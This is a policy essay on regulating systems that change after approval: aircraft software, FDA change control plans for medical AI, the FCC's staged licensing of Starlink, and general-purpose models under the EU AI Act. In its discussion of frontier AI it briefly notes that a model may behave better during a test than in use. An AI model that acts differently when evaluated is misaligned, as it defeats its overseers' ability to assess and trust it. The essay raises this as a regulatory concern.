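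In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it works and how it can fail. They must disclose failures they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any handling characteristic that meets the rules only with the help of software. They must also report any later design change that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must set milestones during certification to check whether a system has changed so much that it should count as novel. It must also approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf.

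If these duties had existed in 2016, Boeing would have had to report that it had made the MCAS software stronger and that a test pilot had responded slowly. The duties still depend on the manufacturer recognising that a change is material, which Boeing's engineers did not do in June 2016.

The evidence on how well the reforms work is incomplete. An expert panel created by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated staff, which made retaliation against them harder but still possible, for example through decisions about pay. The Department of Transportation inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. Two were still open in June 2026. One was to improve procedures in the FAA group that evaluates pilot training, including by keeping written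 records of its approvals. The other, the first on the list, was to update the changed product rule to deal with new technology in old designs and with the exceptions that manufacturers request.

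## Medical software: approving planned changes in advance

Boeing strengthened MCAS after assessing its hazards, and no rule required it to redo the assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, faces a similar problem with medical software that uses AI, because manufacturers want to retrain it as they collect more data. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each change must pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

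### The 510(k) route and chains of equivalence

Many medical devices reach the US market through 510(k), a procedure named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technological differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with no predicate can go through De Novo instead, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. By the end of 2024 the FDA had authorised 95,147 devices through 510(k) or De Novo, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on how regulators should use such plans.

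A manufacturer that modifies its device needs a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in the intended use. For smaller changes, the manufacturer only has to document what it did. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, where almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires an application. In both cases the manufacturer is the first to judge whether its change is material, and the FDA may not hear of a change the manufacturer considers minor.

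Equivalence can also drift. A device that the FDA clears today can serve as the predicate for another tomorrow, so a new device may be the latest in a long chain in which each resembles the one before. Ardaugh and colleagues (2013) studied this by tracing the regulatory ancestry of a hip implant whose ball and socket were both metal. An invented example shows how quickly a chain can move. Suppose each device keeps 90 percent of the original design features that its predicate still had. After seven steps, the share remaining is

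0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

The last device has less than half of the original design, although every comparison along the way found a close match.

### What a plan contains

Congress gave change control plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers all types of device, but the FDA wrote its most detailed advice for AI. It published *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The new version still lets manufacturers update AI software without a new application for each change covered by a plan, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

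A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer must also explain whether people or software will make the changes, how often, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. For example, a hospital's copy could adapt to that hospital's patients.

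The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance, so the manufacturer cannot choose them after seeing the results. Test data must be separate from training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider how to restore an earlier version if an update goes wrong.

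The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

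For each change, the manufacturer still has to produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but now keeps it in its own files. This saves both sides time, but it also means the FDA relies on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly and to recognise when a change falls outside the plan.

### Which changes fall inside a plan

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software reads chest X-rays and flags those in which a patient's feeding tube may be misplaced, so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. The manufacturer tested the software on certain X-ray machines. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to catch more misplaced tubes and to extend its use to other machines.

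After authorisation, the manufacturer collects new images and retrains the model as the protocol describes. The retrained model finds misplaced tubes at the higher rate the plan specified, and its performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to that on the old ones. The manufacturer updates the label, records the change and releases the new version without a submission to the FDA.

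The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the software to detect pneumothorax, a condition in which air escapes into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer still needs a new submission because the plan did not mention pneumothorax. The FDA never agreed on what result would be good enough for this condition or considered what happens to a patient if the software misses it.

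The FDA's other examples draw the line in similar places.

| Device | Change inside the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, but checked against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
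| Intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming that the monitor can predict instability before it begins |

The ventilator example shows that a planned change still needs a new submission if the manufacturer tests it in an unplanned way. In the intensive-care monitor example, the manufacturer retrained the model to detect instability better and found that the model had also learned to predict instability. Even narrow software can therefore gain an ability its developer did not foresee.

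### Which version to compare with

Plans could make drift worse, since a manufacturer can release many updates between reviews. Section 515C limits this. If a device with a plan serves as a predicate, the new device must match the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. The FDA's monitor example also compares each retrained model with the original device.

Suppose the original monitor catches 92 percent of cases and the plan lets an updated version miss up to 2 percentage points more of them in exchange for fewer false alarms (the figures are invented). If the manufacturer compared each update with the previous version, five updates could lower the detection rate to 82 percent. If it had to compare each update with the original, the plan would not allow a rate below 90 percent.

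The reference point can still move, because a version that includes the planned changes can become a predicate if the manufacturer later submits it and the FDA clears it. The FDA wants a summary of the earlier changes with that submission but does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The new reference point therefore depends partly on tests that only the manufacturer has examined.

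An update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, involved both kinds of comparison. The program had received De Novo authorisation together with a plan for future changes. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original, on data from patients whose scans were not used in the retraining. For subgroups of patients, the test was whether it did at least about as well as the previous version. If later updates follow the same approach, the results for a subgroup could get slightly worse each time while overall accuracy still meets the targets.

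### Use and monitoring so far

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026. That total includes devices with and without change control plans. Most of these devices change little after release. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI already on the market, reports that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. A locked model is easier to regulate, but its accuracy may decline as hospitals buy new equipment or begin to treat different patients.

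One reason for caution may be that a plan covers only the changes a manufacturer can predict when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European rules, observes that developers of innovative AI devices often cannot predict these changes. Regulators elsewhere are still interested. Under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider defined in advance do not need a new assessment. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for countries that want to adopt plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

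Monitoring after release is weaker than the review before it. The FDA keeps a database of reported adverse events, such as injuries, but *AEGIS* points out that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so the database cannot reveal it. If a program that once missed 5 tumours in 100 now misses 8, each case may look ordinary to the doctor involved. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers whether they have a plan to monitor performance in real use and, if they don't, why they think it is unnecessary. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. Owens said that large academic hospitals examine their AI tools closely, but it is often unclear who must make sure the tools keep working.

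Experience with medicines suggests that promises to study a product after approval need enforcement. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments (31 percent) to carry out further studies.

### Models that somebody else updates

Change control plans suit software that does one job and are harder to apply to generative AI, which produces text or images in response to almost any request. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. In August it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for advice and sets no policy.

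The paper acknowledges that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test. The FDA is therefore considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, with examinations, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also points to a gap in the existing quality rules. They require new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, but a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change.

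Many of these devices will run on a large model that another company built. The device manufacturer may know as little as the regulator about how the model works or when its developer will change it. The FDA wants to know how manufacturers could detect such updates, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract could require the developer to give notice of updates, or to keep an old version running while the manufacturer tests the new one.

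The FDA has also proposed a confidential file that model developers could submit voluntarily. A device manufacturer could refer to it in an application without seeing the developer's secrets. Firms that supply drug ingredients or capsules can already submit similar files. But a developer with many other customers may see little reason to take part, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that the finished device is safe.

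### Carpenter on an FDA for frontier AI

Several politicians and researchers have proposed an agency like the FDA for the most capable AI models. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, examined the idea in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and then in the paper with Ezell. Carpenter starts from the premise that the FDA practises approval regulation, which combines required tests with a veto, whereas a rule that only requires firms to report their tests includes no veto.

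Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next application. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this gives companies a reason to test thoroughly and follow the regulator's methods. The ratchet effect creates an opposing incentive for firms to hide what they can do for fear of stricter terms. Which incentive is stronger would depend on whether an AI regulator rewarded openness with faster decisions or responded to it with new demands.

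Carpenter and Ezell find that the system works for medicines because of conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. The first is a clear unit to regulate. A drug is a molecule, and thousands of patients take the same one, so researchers can combine the patients' experiences. Frontier AI lacks such a unit because a model's developer and customers can keep altering it after release, and it is unclear which alterations create a new model that needs its own approval. The regulator may also learn little about one version from evidence about another.

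The second condition is knowledge of what can go wrong. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how likely it is. For frontier AI, Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two deeper kinds of uncertainty. In the first, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible harms but cannot put probabilities on them. In the second, nobody has yet imagined the harm. Testers can only try scenarios they think of. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

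Drug regulators can also see who is developing what, because companies must register experimental drugs before trying them on people, and clinics and insurers would notice an unregistered one. An AI developer can train a model without announcing it, although the computing power required may reveal the training. Approval before sale may also come too late for AI, because a thief could copy and use an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug poses little danger in storage. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring permission for large training runs. Later proposals in Congress would require permission before release.

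They conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, but they don't rule out such regulation. US drug regulation began in 1906 without a power to block new drugs. The US added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. On this view, governments could start with registration, incident reports and better tests, and learn from them whether a veto would work. Carpenter adds in an earlier essay that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so a government could try parts of the FDA model without committing to all of it.

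The weakness of this approach is that drug regulation often advanced after disasters. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst harms from AI could be hard to recover from, which would leave no chance to apply the lesson. Gradual learning makes the most sense for risks that first cause small, survivable harms.

### Why a plan needs foresight and a fixed use

A change control plan avoids some of these difficulties because the regulator needs to judge only whether certain changes, checked in a certain way, will leave a device fit for one purpose, not whether the technology is safe in general. The manufacturer must be able to list its next steps and define success in advance. The feeding-tube manufacturer can do both because it knows that it will want more data and more X-ray machines, and a radiologist can check whether each tube is in the right place.

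A frontier developer's plan could list some of its next steps, such as a larger training run, but it could not reliably list the resulting abilities, which are what the regulator most wants to know. The developer could promise to stop if a test revealed a dangerous ability, but that promise would cover only abilities for which somebody has written a test.

The FDA also requires every planned change to stay within the device's intended use, and generally within the specific conditions and patients for which the manufacturer offers it. The agency considers most changes to those conditions or patients too difficult to assess in advance. A general-purpose model has no comparable limit. A regulator could accept "general assistance" as the intended use, but then almost nothing the developer added would fall outside it. If the regulator instead treated each new ability as a new use, almost every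 release would need a full review.

The manufacturer of the intensive-care monitor had to go back to the FDA because it wanted to advertise the monitor's unexpected ability to predict instability. But people can use a chatbot's abilities without the developer advertising them, since millions of customers will try things the developer never mentioned.

Plans could still cover a frontier developer's routine work. For example, a developer could agree in advance on how it will test a repair to a model's safety filter, and compare each repaired version with the one outsiders last examined. That would leave reviewers more time for new models and new abilities, for which no plan can set the pass marks in advance.

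## Starlink: licensing a satellite network that keeps growing

A medical software company with a change control plan has to list its changes in advance. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has asked for less foresight from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. It approved some of the satellites SpaceX wanted and watched how they performed before deciding whether to approve more. This staged authorisation gives the regulator evidence from real satellites. But each stage also adds customers and investment, so, as in Collingridge's dilemma, the FCC knows most about the network when the next stage is hardest to refuse.

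Satellite operators need an FCC licence because their satellites transmit radio signals, though the licence also carries conditions on orbits and debris. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, explains that the agency assigns frequencies to commercial operators so that they don't interfere with each other. It also sets launch deadlines so that no operator holds unused frequencies that others want.

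### From 4,400 satellites to a million

Most of the dates and numbers below come from the FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026), its January decision on the second batch of second-generation satellites.

| Date | Application or decision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | FCC licenses about 4,400 first-generation satellites | In force, with later changes |
| May 2020 | SpaceX applies for a second generation, up to 29,988 satellites after amendments | FCC has granted 15,000; it deferred the other 14,988 in January 2026 |
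| April 2021 | FCC lets first-generation satellites fly in lower orbits | In force |
| December 2022 | FCC grants 7,500 second-generation satellites, at 525 to 535 km | In force; requests to reconsider were still pending in January 2026 |
| December 2023 | FCC allows satellites that can connect to ordinary mobile phones, but only for short antenna tests | Overtaken by the next grant |
| November 2024 | FCC allows full phone service in the US, and orbits at 340 to 360 km | In force |
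| 9 January 2026 | FCC grants a second 7,500 | In force; SpaceX must launch half of the 15,000 by December 2028 and the rest by December 2031 |
| 30 January 2026 | SpaceX applies for up to one million data-centre satellites | Decided in November |
| 25 November 2026 | FCC authorises up to one million, deferring part of the application | In force; opponents want to overturn it |

Before the January 2026 grant, the FCC counted 11,908 authorised satellites across both generations. Subtracting the 7,500 second-generation satellites authorised in December 2022 leaves 4,408 from the first generation, so the December 2022 grant multiplied the total by 2.7. The January 2026 grant multiplied it by 1.6, to 19,408, and the November 2026 decision multiplied it by more than 50. When SpaceX applied, operators worldwide had 16,910 satellites in orbit, according to European Space Agency figures in Broadband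 Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026).

SpaceX filed the million-satellite application three weeks after the FCC approved the second 7,500 satellites. SpaceX is unlikely to have come up with the plan in that time, so it probably knew while the FCC was still considering the 7,500 that it would soon ask for far more. The FCC's January decision does not mention the plan.

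### Granting half and deferring half

SpaceX asked the FCC to decide on all 29,988 second-generation satellites together, but the FCC chose to "proceed incrementally". In January 2026 it approved more satellites after evaluating the ones already launched, and deferred a decision on the rest, including any that would fly above 600 km. Height matters because a satellite that fails in a low orbit soon falls and burns up, while one that fails higher up can remain a collision risk for years.

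Every six months, SpaceX must report to the FCC how many close approaches its satellites had to other objects, and how many of these led it to move a satellite or contact another operator. It must also list satellites that it retired early, that re-entered the atmosphere or that it can no longer steer, and say when its collision-avoidance system was not working.

Under one license condition, SpaceX must stop launching second-generation satellites if the years its failed satellites will remain in orbit add up to more than 100, and it may not resume until the FCC approves a new debris plan. Twenty-one failed satellites that each took five years to fall would exceed the limit. The FCC does not have to prove that anything dangerous has happened. It kept the limit at 100 when it doubled the number of satellites it allowed, so the failure rate it will tolerate has halved. Amazon, which is building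 a rival network, and the Canadian operator Telesat asked the FCC to drop the condition. SpaceX did not, and it had supported imposing the condition on other operators.

The reports gave evidence against one of the main objections from 2022. Opponents had applied the first generation's failure rate to 29,988 satellites and predicted hundreds or thousands of dead ones. SpaceX recorded 6 satellites that it could not dispose of properly in its first year of reporting on the first generation, and 2 in the equivalent year for the second. The FCC conceded that the comparison was imperfect, since SpaceX had been flying the first generation for about two years before it began to report. The second generation's count was lower even though it included that generation's earliest and least tested satellites. But these are counts, and comparing failure rates would also require the number of satellites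 in each group. SpaceX had also tested new satellites in very low orbits, and in 2023 it removed 20 of them before they could fail higher up.

This evidence came from satellites that differ from the ones the FCC later approved. The upgraded second-generation satellites are larger, and the FCC acknowledged that they "remain untested on orbit". The FCC knew about the difference and judged the older satellites a good enough guide, whereas the FAA certified the 737 MAX without knowing that the analysis it relied on covered an earlier version of the plane's software.

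Nearly all the operating data came from SpaceX, so the FCC relied on objectors to challenge it, but many of them dropped out. Scientists, universities and amateur groups wrote to the FCC about astronomy in 2022, but only the satellite operator Viasat raised their concerns in the later proceeding. A subsidiary of Eutelsat, another operator, withdrew its objections. EchoStar had objected to SpaceX's use of certain frequencies and then agreed to sell them to SpaceX. The FCC still considered the old comments, but it counted the lack of new evidence against them. An astronomy society may manage to take part in only one round, while a company whose business depends on the result will take part in all of them.

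### What SpaceX added, and what needed permission

The FCC first licensed Starlink to provide broadband through dish antennas. *SpaceX gets FCC permission to launch another 7,500 Starlink satellites* (Brodkin, 2026) reports that the December 2022 grant excluded service to mobile phones. A year later the FCC let SpaceX launch satellites equipped for phone service, but SpaceX could use that equipment only to check the antennas, for up to 10 days after deployment. The FCC did not authorize full service until November 2024. By then SpaceX could already have had the hardware in orbit, and a refusal would have left it unused.

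| Addition | New FCC permission? |
|---|---|
| Service direct to mobile phones | Yes, in 2023 for the equipment and in 2024 for the service |
| New frequency bands | Yes, in several decisions from 2023 to 2026 |
| Larger second-generation satellites | Yes, but within size limits the FCC had already considered |
| Moving satellites among approved orbits | No, but SpaceX must update its filings with the International Telecommunication Union |
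| Selling the licensed broadband service to armed forces | No, because the licence does not restrict who the customers are |
| Data centres in orbit | Yes, as a separate constellation |

SpaceX prepared for the larger satellites years in advance. Its application for the second generation gave the FCC dimensions bigger than those of the satellites it then meant to launch. The FCC approved its debris plan on that basis, and in 2026 found that the upgraded satellites were still within the limits. This resembles a change control plan, except that SpaceX described only the largest satellite it might build, which let the FCC judge the collision risk without knowing what SpaceX would build. The same method would not work for a new function, because a function has no maximum size.

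The trigger for review is narrow enough that SpaceX can add military customers without a new application, because the FCC's licence covers orbits, frequencies and types of transmission. SpaceX also has a separate military version of the network called Starshield. The FCC does not license satellites that belong to the US government, and another agency manages their frequencies.

SpaceX needed permission for its data centres because they are new satellites that use radio. It could probably have put a more powerful computer on an existing type of Starlink satellite without new permission, provided the satellite's size, orbit and transmissions stayed within the licence. The FCC has no particular reason to examine the computing itself, which is an add-on function.

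In 2021 Amazon and OneWeb opposed SpaceX's move to lower orbits, and rivals argued that its repeated modifications of the 2018 licence amounted to a new constellation, which would need a more rigorous review. The FCC disagreed, according to techyes' *Fcc approves spacex starlink lower orbits against amazon rival objections*. Critics of aviation's changed product rule make a similar argument, that many changes can pass separately without anyone examining their combined effect. In Starlink's case, though, the move to lower orbits made the network safer, because failed satellites fall sooner from there.

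Conditions can also loosen from one stage to the next. In certain bands, the FCC originally let SpaceX point only one beam at a time, on a given frequency, at any one place. The rule protects satellites in much higher orbits from interference, and rivals had doubted that SpaceX would follow it. In 2022 the FCC extended the rule to the second generation of satellites after SpaceX said it intended to operate that way. In October 2024 SpaceX asked the FCC to drop the rule, and in January 2026 the FCC agreed, allowing up to eight beams in one of the main bands. The FCC had some reason to agree, since SpaceX had tested the stronger signals in countries including Romania, Colombia and Nigeria. It also limited the change to the United States and can withdraw it if harmful interference occurs. But people who accepted the 2022 grant because of the one-beam rule got a network that later operated without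 it.

### Cumulative effects

FCC rules treat a satellite that can manoeuvre effectively as having no risk of collision unless there is evidence to the contrary. SpaceX is more careful than many operators. It moves a satellite whenever the chance of a collision is at least one in a million, a threshold about 100 times stricter than a number of others use. It accepts smaller risks, and these accumulate. Suppose a fleet has 200,000 encounters a year, each with a one in two million chance of a collision (the figures are invented). The chance of at least one collision in a year is then

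1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.095

or nearly 10 percent. Opponents raised this kind of residual risk in 2022, as well as debris too small to track. The FCC held that it had dealt with both in earlier decisions.

The effect of burnt-up satellites on the atmosphere is harder to judge, because nobody knows how large it is. The National Environmental Policy Act makes US agencies study the environmental effects of major decisions, but an agency can exempt types of decision it considers normally harmless. The FCC exempts satellite licences, so an objector has to show a specific likely harm before the agency will study it. In 2022 the FCC found that objectors had not shown one. The US Government Accountability Office had examined the science that year, and the FCC cited its work as confirming that the effects were uncertain and that further study would be useful. A federal appeals court upheld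 the FCC's approach.

In January 2026 the FCC reached the same conclusion, noting that opponents had presented no new information in three years. The Ukrainian Congress Committee of America had estimated how many tons of satellites would re-enter each day, but the FCC wanted evidence of how re-entry would affect the atmosphere. SpaceX has promised to work with scientists on ways to measure these effects. Its six-monthly reports must identify the satellites that re-entered, but need not include what those satellites released. Approving the network in stages gave the FCC three years to commission or require measurements, and it then treated the remaining uncertainty as a reason to proceed. The FAA reviews the environmental effects of launches, and the FCC does not repeat that work.

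The FCC's position on astronomy changed within a year. It had required SpaceX to work with NASA, the National Science Foundation and astronomers to reduce the sunlight its satellites reflect. SpaceX darkened the satellites, angled reflections away from Earth and published detailed tracking data. It acknowledged that people can still see the satellites with the naked eye just after launch and while they climb or descend. In January 2026 the FCC found these efforts sufficient and said that continuing to monitor astronomy was part of its duty to serve the public interest. Smith reports that in November it ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society replied that no other licensing agency could take these concerns into account.

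The new satellites will be 70 to 75 metres across and fly at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Part of that range is above 600 km, the altitude at which the FCC had deferred some Starlink satellites ten months earlier. Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026) reported criticism that the FCC had approved the satellites without an environmental review. In early December, opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the decision, according to *Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026).

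### The case for moving quickly

The FCC justifies quick approval mainly by the benefits to people who use the network. Its January 2026 decision cites letters from a health charity, a tribal government in Alaska and a cruise company, and says the new satellites will bring faster service to places that cables do not reach. The agency also wants American companies to dominate space. Some improvements make the network safer. A slow review of the lower orbits approved in January, for example, would have kept satellites in riskier orbits for longer.

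In July 2026 the FCC (2026) rewrote its satellite licensing rules. The new rules set fixed criteria for deciding when an application serves the public interest, reserve closer review for exceptional cases, and require operators to share data that help them track objects in space. An industry group quoted in Breaking Defense's *FCC approves satellite spectrum license streamlining* (2026) called the overhaul "a critical step" for American innovation. Fixed criteria speed up decisions and make it harder to favour a particular company. They are less useful for a proposal unlike any the agency has seen, which has to be treated as an exceptional case.

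SpaceX defended its plan for orbital data centres in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), arguing that demand for AI computing is surging and that satellites could meet it with abundant solar power. The FCC (2026) quoted SpaceX in a public notice describing the project as a first step towards its ultimate aim, a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power". But SpaceX had warned investors that its orbital computing plans were unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026). What a developer must tell its investors may therefore include information that regulators won't find in its licence application.

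### What staging achieves

Licensing in stages worked best for satellite failures. Faults show up early in a small fleet, operators can count them, and the licence sets the number of failures at which launches must stop. Staging also let the FCC refuse part of a request without shutting the network down. SpaceX applied for its second generation in 2020, and in January 2026 the FCC was still withholding approval for almost half of it, so the FCC could still refuse after its earlier grants.

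Earlier approvals made it harder for the FCC to refuse later ones. Each batch of satellites brought in customers who could write letters supporting the next, while evidence of harm depended on objectors with less to gain. The FCC's deadlines, meant to stop companies hoarding frequencies, add to the pressure. They require SpaceX to have 7,500 second-generation satellites operating by December 2028, whether or not anyone has measured their effect on the atmosphere by then.

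The November 2026 authorisation sets the minimum number of satellites SpaceX must launch by certain dates, whereas in 2022 the FCC set the maximum it could launch before seeking another decision. SpaceX must launch its first data-centre satellite by November 2033, 10 percent of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The first 10 percent would be 100,000 satellites, about five times as many as the FCC has authorised for Starlink. The 14-page order carries conditions (Boucher 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*) and defers part of the application. But a licence for a few thousand data-centre satellites would have let the FCC see how the new design performs before allowing more. The agency could also have made the next grant depend on measurements, paid for by SpaceX, of the satellites' brightness and of what they release when they burn up.

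## The EU AI Act: a law about uses meets general-purpose models

The FCC licenses Starlink's orbits and frequencies and mostly lets SpaceX decide what the network is used for. The European Commission, by contrast, proposed an AI Act on 21 April 2021 that sorted AI systems by their intended purpose.

The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It listed others as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. Developers would have to assess software for high-risk uses before selling it. Chatbots would have to disclose that they were machines. Most other software would face no new requirements.

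A system's intended purpose was whatever its developer named in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. That definition works for a program that reads X-rays, and the FDA's rules for medical software rest on the same idea, but it works badly for a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do many tasks and that firms can build into many products. A model whose developer names no purpose falls into none of the high-risk categories. But if officials count everything the model could do, it falls into nearly all of them, and the developer has to assess it for exams, loans and border checks without knowing whether anyone will use it for them. Such models already existed in 2021. OpenAI had been selling access since 2020 to GPT-3, which could write essays and simple programs on request.

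### How general-purpose models got into the Act

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the Act, notes that the first draft did not include general-purpose models and points to the rapid spread of generative AI. But the member governments had noticed the gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A year earlier Slovenia, which was chairing their talks, had suggested leaving general-purpose systems outside the law until someone gave them a regulated purpose. On 6 December 2022 the governments agreed on a stricter rule, under which developers whose general-purpose systems could serve high-risk purposes would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would work out later.

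ChatGPT made the question urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the developers of large models, regardless of how customers used the models. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise in December 2023 kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added heavier ones for the most capable. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties on these models began a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

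China's timing was even worse. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, its internet regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The rules required companies to label synthetic content and tell users about it. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, argues that public use of generative AI then grew so quickly that the rules became inadequate and even their terminology looked dated. The regulator had new measures on "generative AI" in force by 15 August 2023.

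Neuillé's verdict is a little harsh. The 2022 rules already covered software that answers questions in text, and they stayed in force alongside the new measures. The Chinese officials had failed to foresee how many people would soon use the technology and for what. They responded in less than nine months, while the EU was still negotiating the first version of its AI Act.

### How functions arrive after release

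Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts its training material well. After release, the developer or a customer can add functions to it in several ways.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand letters from a bank to its customers. It changes the model's weights, and therefore what the model can do or tends to do.

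Giving a model tools does not change its weights. A language model only produces text, but a programmer can write software that detects text in a certain format, runs it as a command and returns the result to the model. The model can then look up an account by writing a database query, or move money by writing a payment order.

Agent software runs a model in a loop. The program gives the model a goal, carries out the step the model proposes, shows it the result and prompts it for the next step, sometimes for hours. The program may also keep notes for the model, split a job among several copies or have one copy check another's work.

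In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect of such additions from other researchers' published results. They converted each result into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a tool raises a model's test score from 40 to 50, and a model without the tool would need five times the training compute to reach 50, the gain is 5. Most of the additions they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. An addition that helped with one task often did little for another, so the gains cannot simply be multiplied together.

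A later experiment isolated the effect of agent software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a simple coding agent rewrite its own software, test the new versions and build on the promising ones. The share of real programming problems it solved rose from 20 to 50 percent, although nobody retrained the underlying model. Newer models have long since passed that score, but the gain came entirely from software that a customer could have written, and a regulator who had examined only the model would not have detected it.

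Models may eventually also learn from use. Wilf-Townsend (2025) explained in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no company had yet released a general-purpose model that updates its own weights through everyday work. There were partial versions. For example, the coding company Cursor was updating one of its models several times a day, and some chatbots kept notes about their users. If full continual learning arrives, there could be at least as many different models as users. An audit before release would cover only the model everyone started with, but a customer's copy might later gain a dangerous ability or lose a safeguard without the customer intending it.

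### One model for life

The Act places continuing duties on developers of general-purpose models instead of requiring them to get approval. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out these duties. Every developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and hand it over on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the paperwork.

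The Act imposes heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) is presumed to have. These developers must notify the Commission, test their models (including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave), and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

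The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) largely avoid Carpenter and Ezell's problem of deciding when an altered model becomes a new one. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its first large training run, and it remains the same model whatever its developer later does to it, before or after release. The developer must keep the documents current throughout the model's life, as well as the risk assessment if the model has systemic risk.

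This prevents a developer from escaping its duties by calling an update minor. It also means that a version with far greater abilities can legally count as the same model as its predecessor, so releasing it does not by itself trigger an outside examination.

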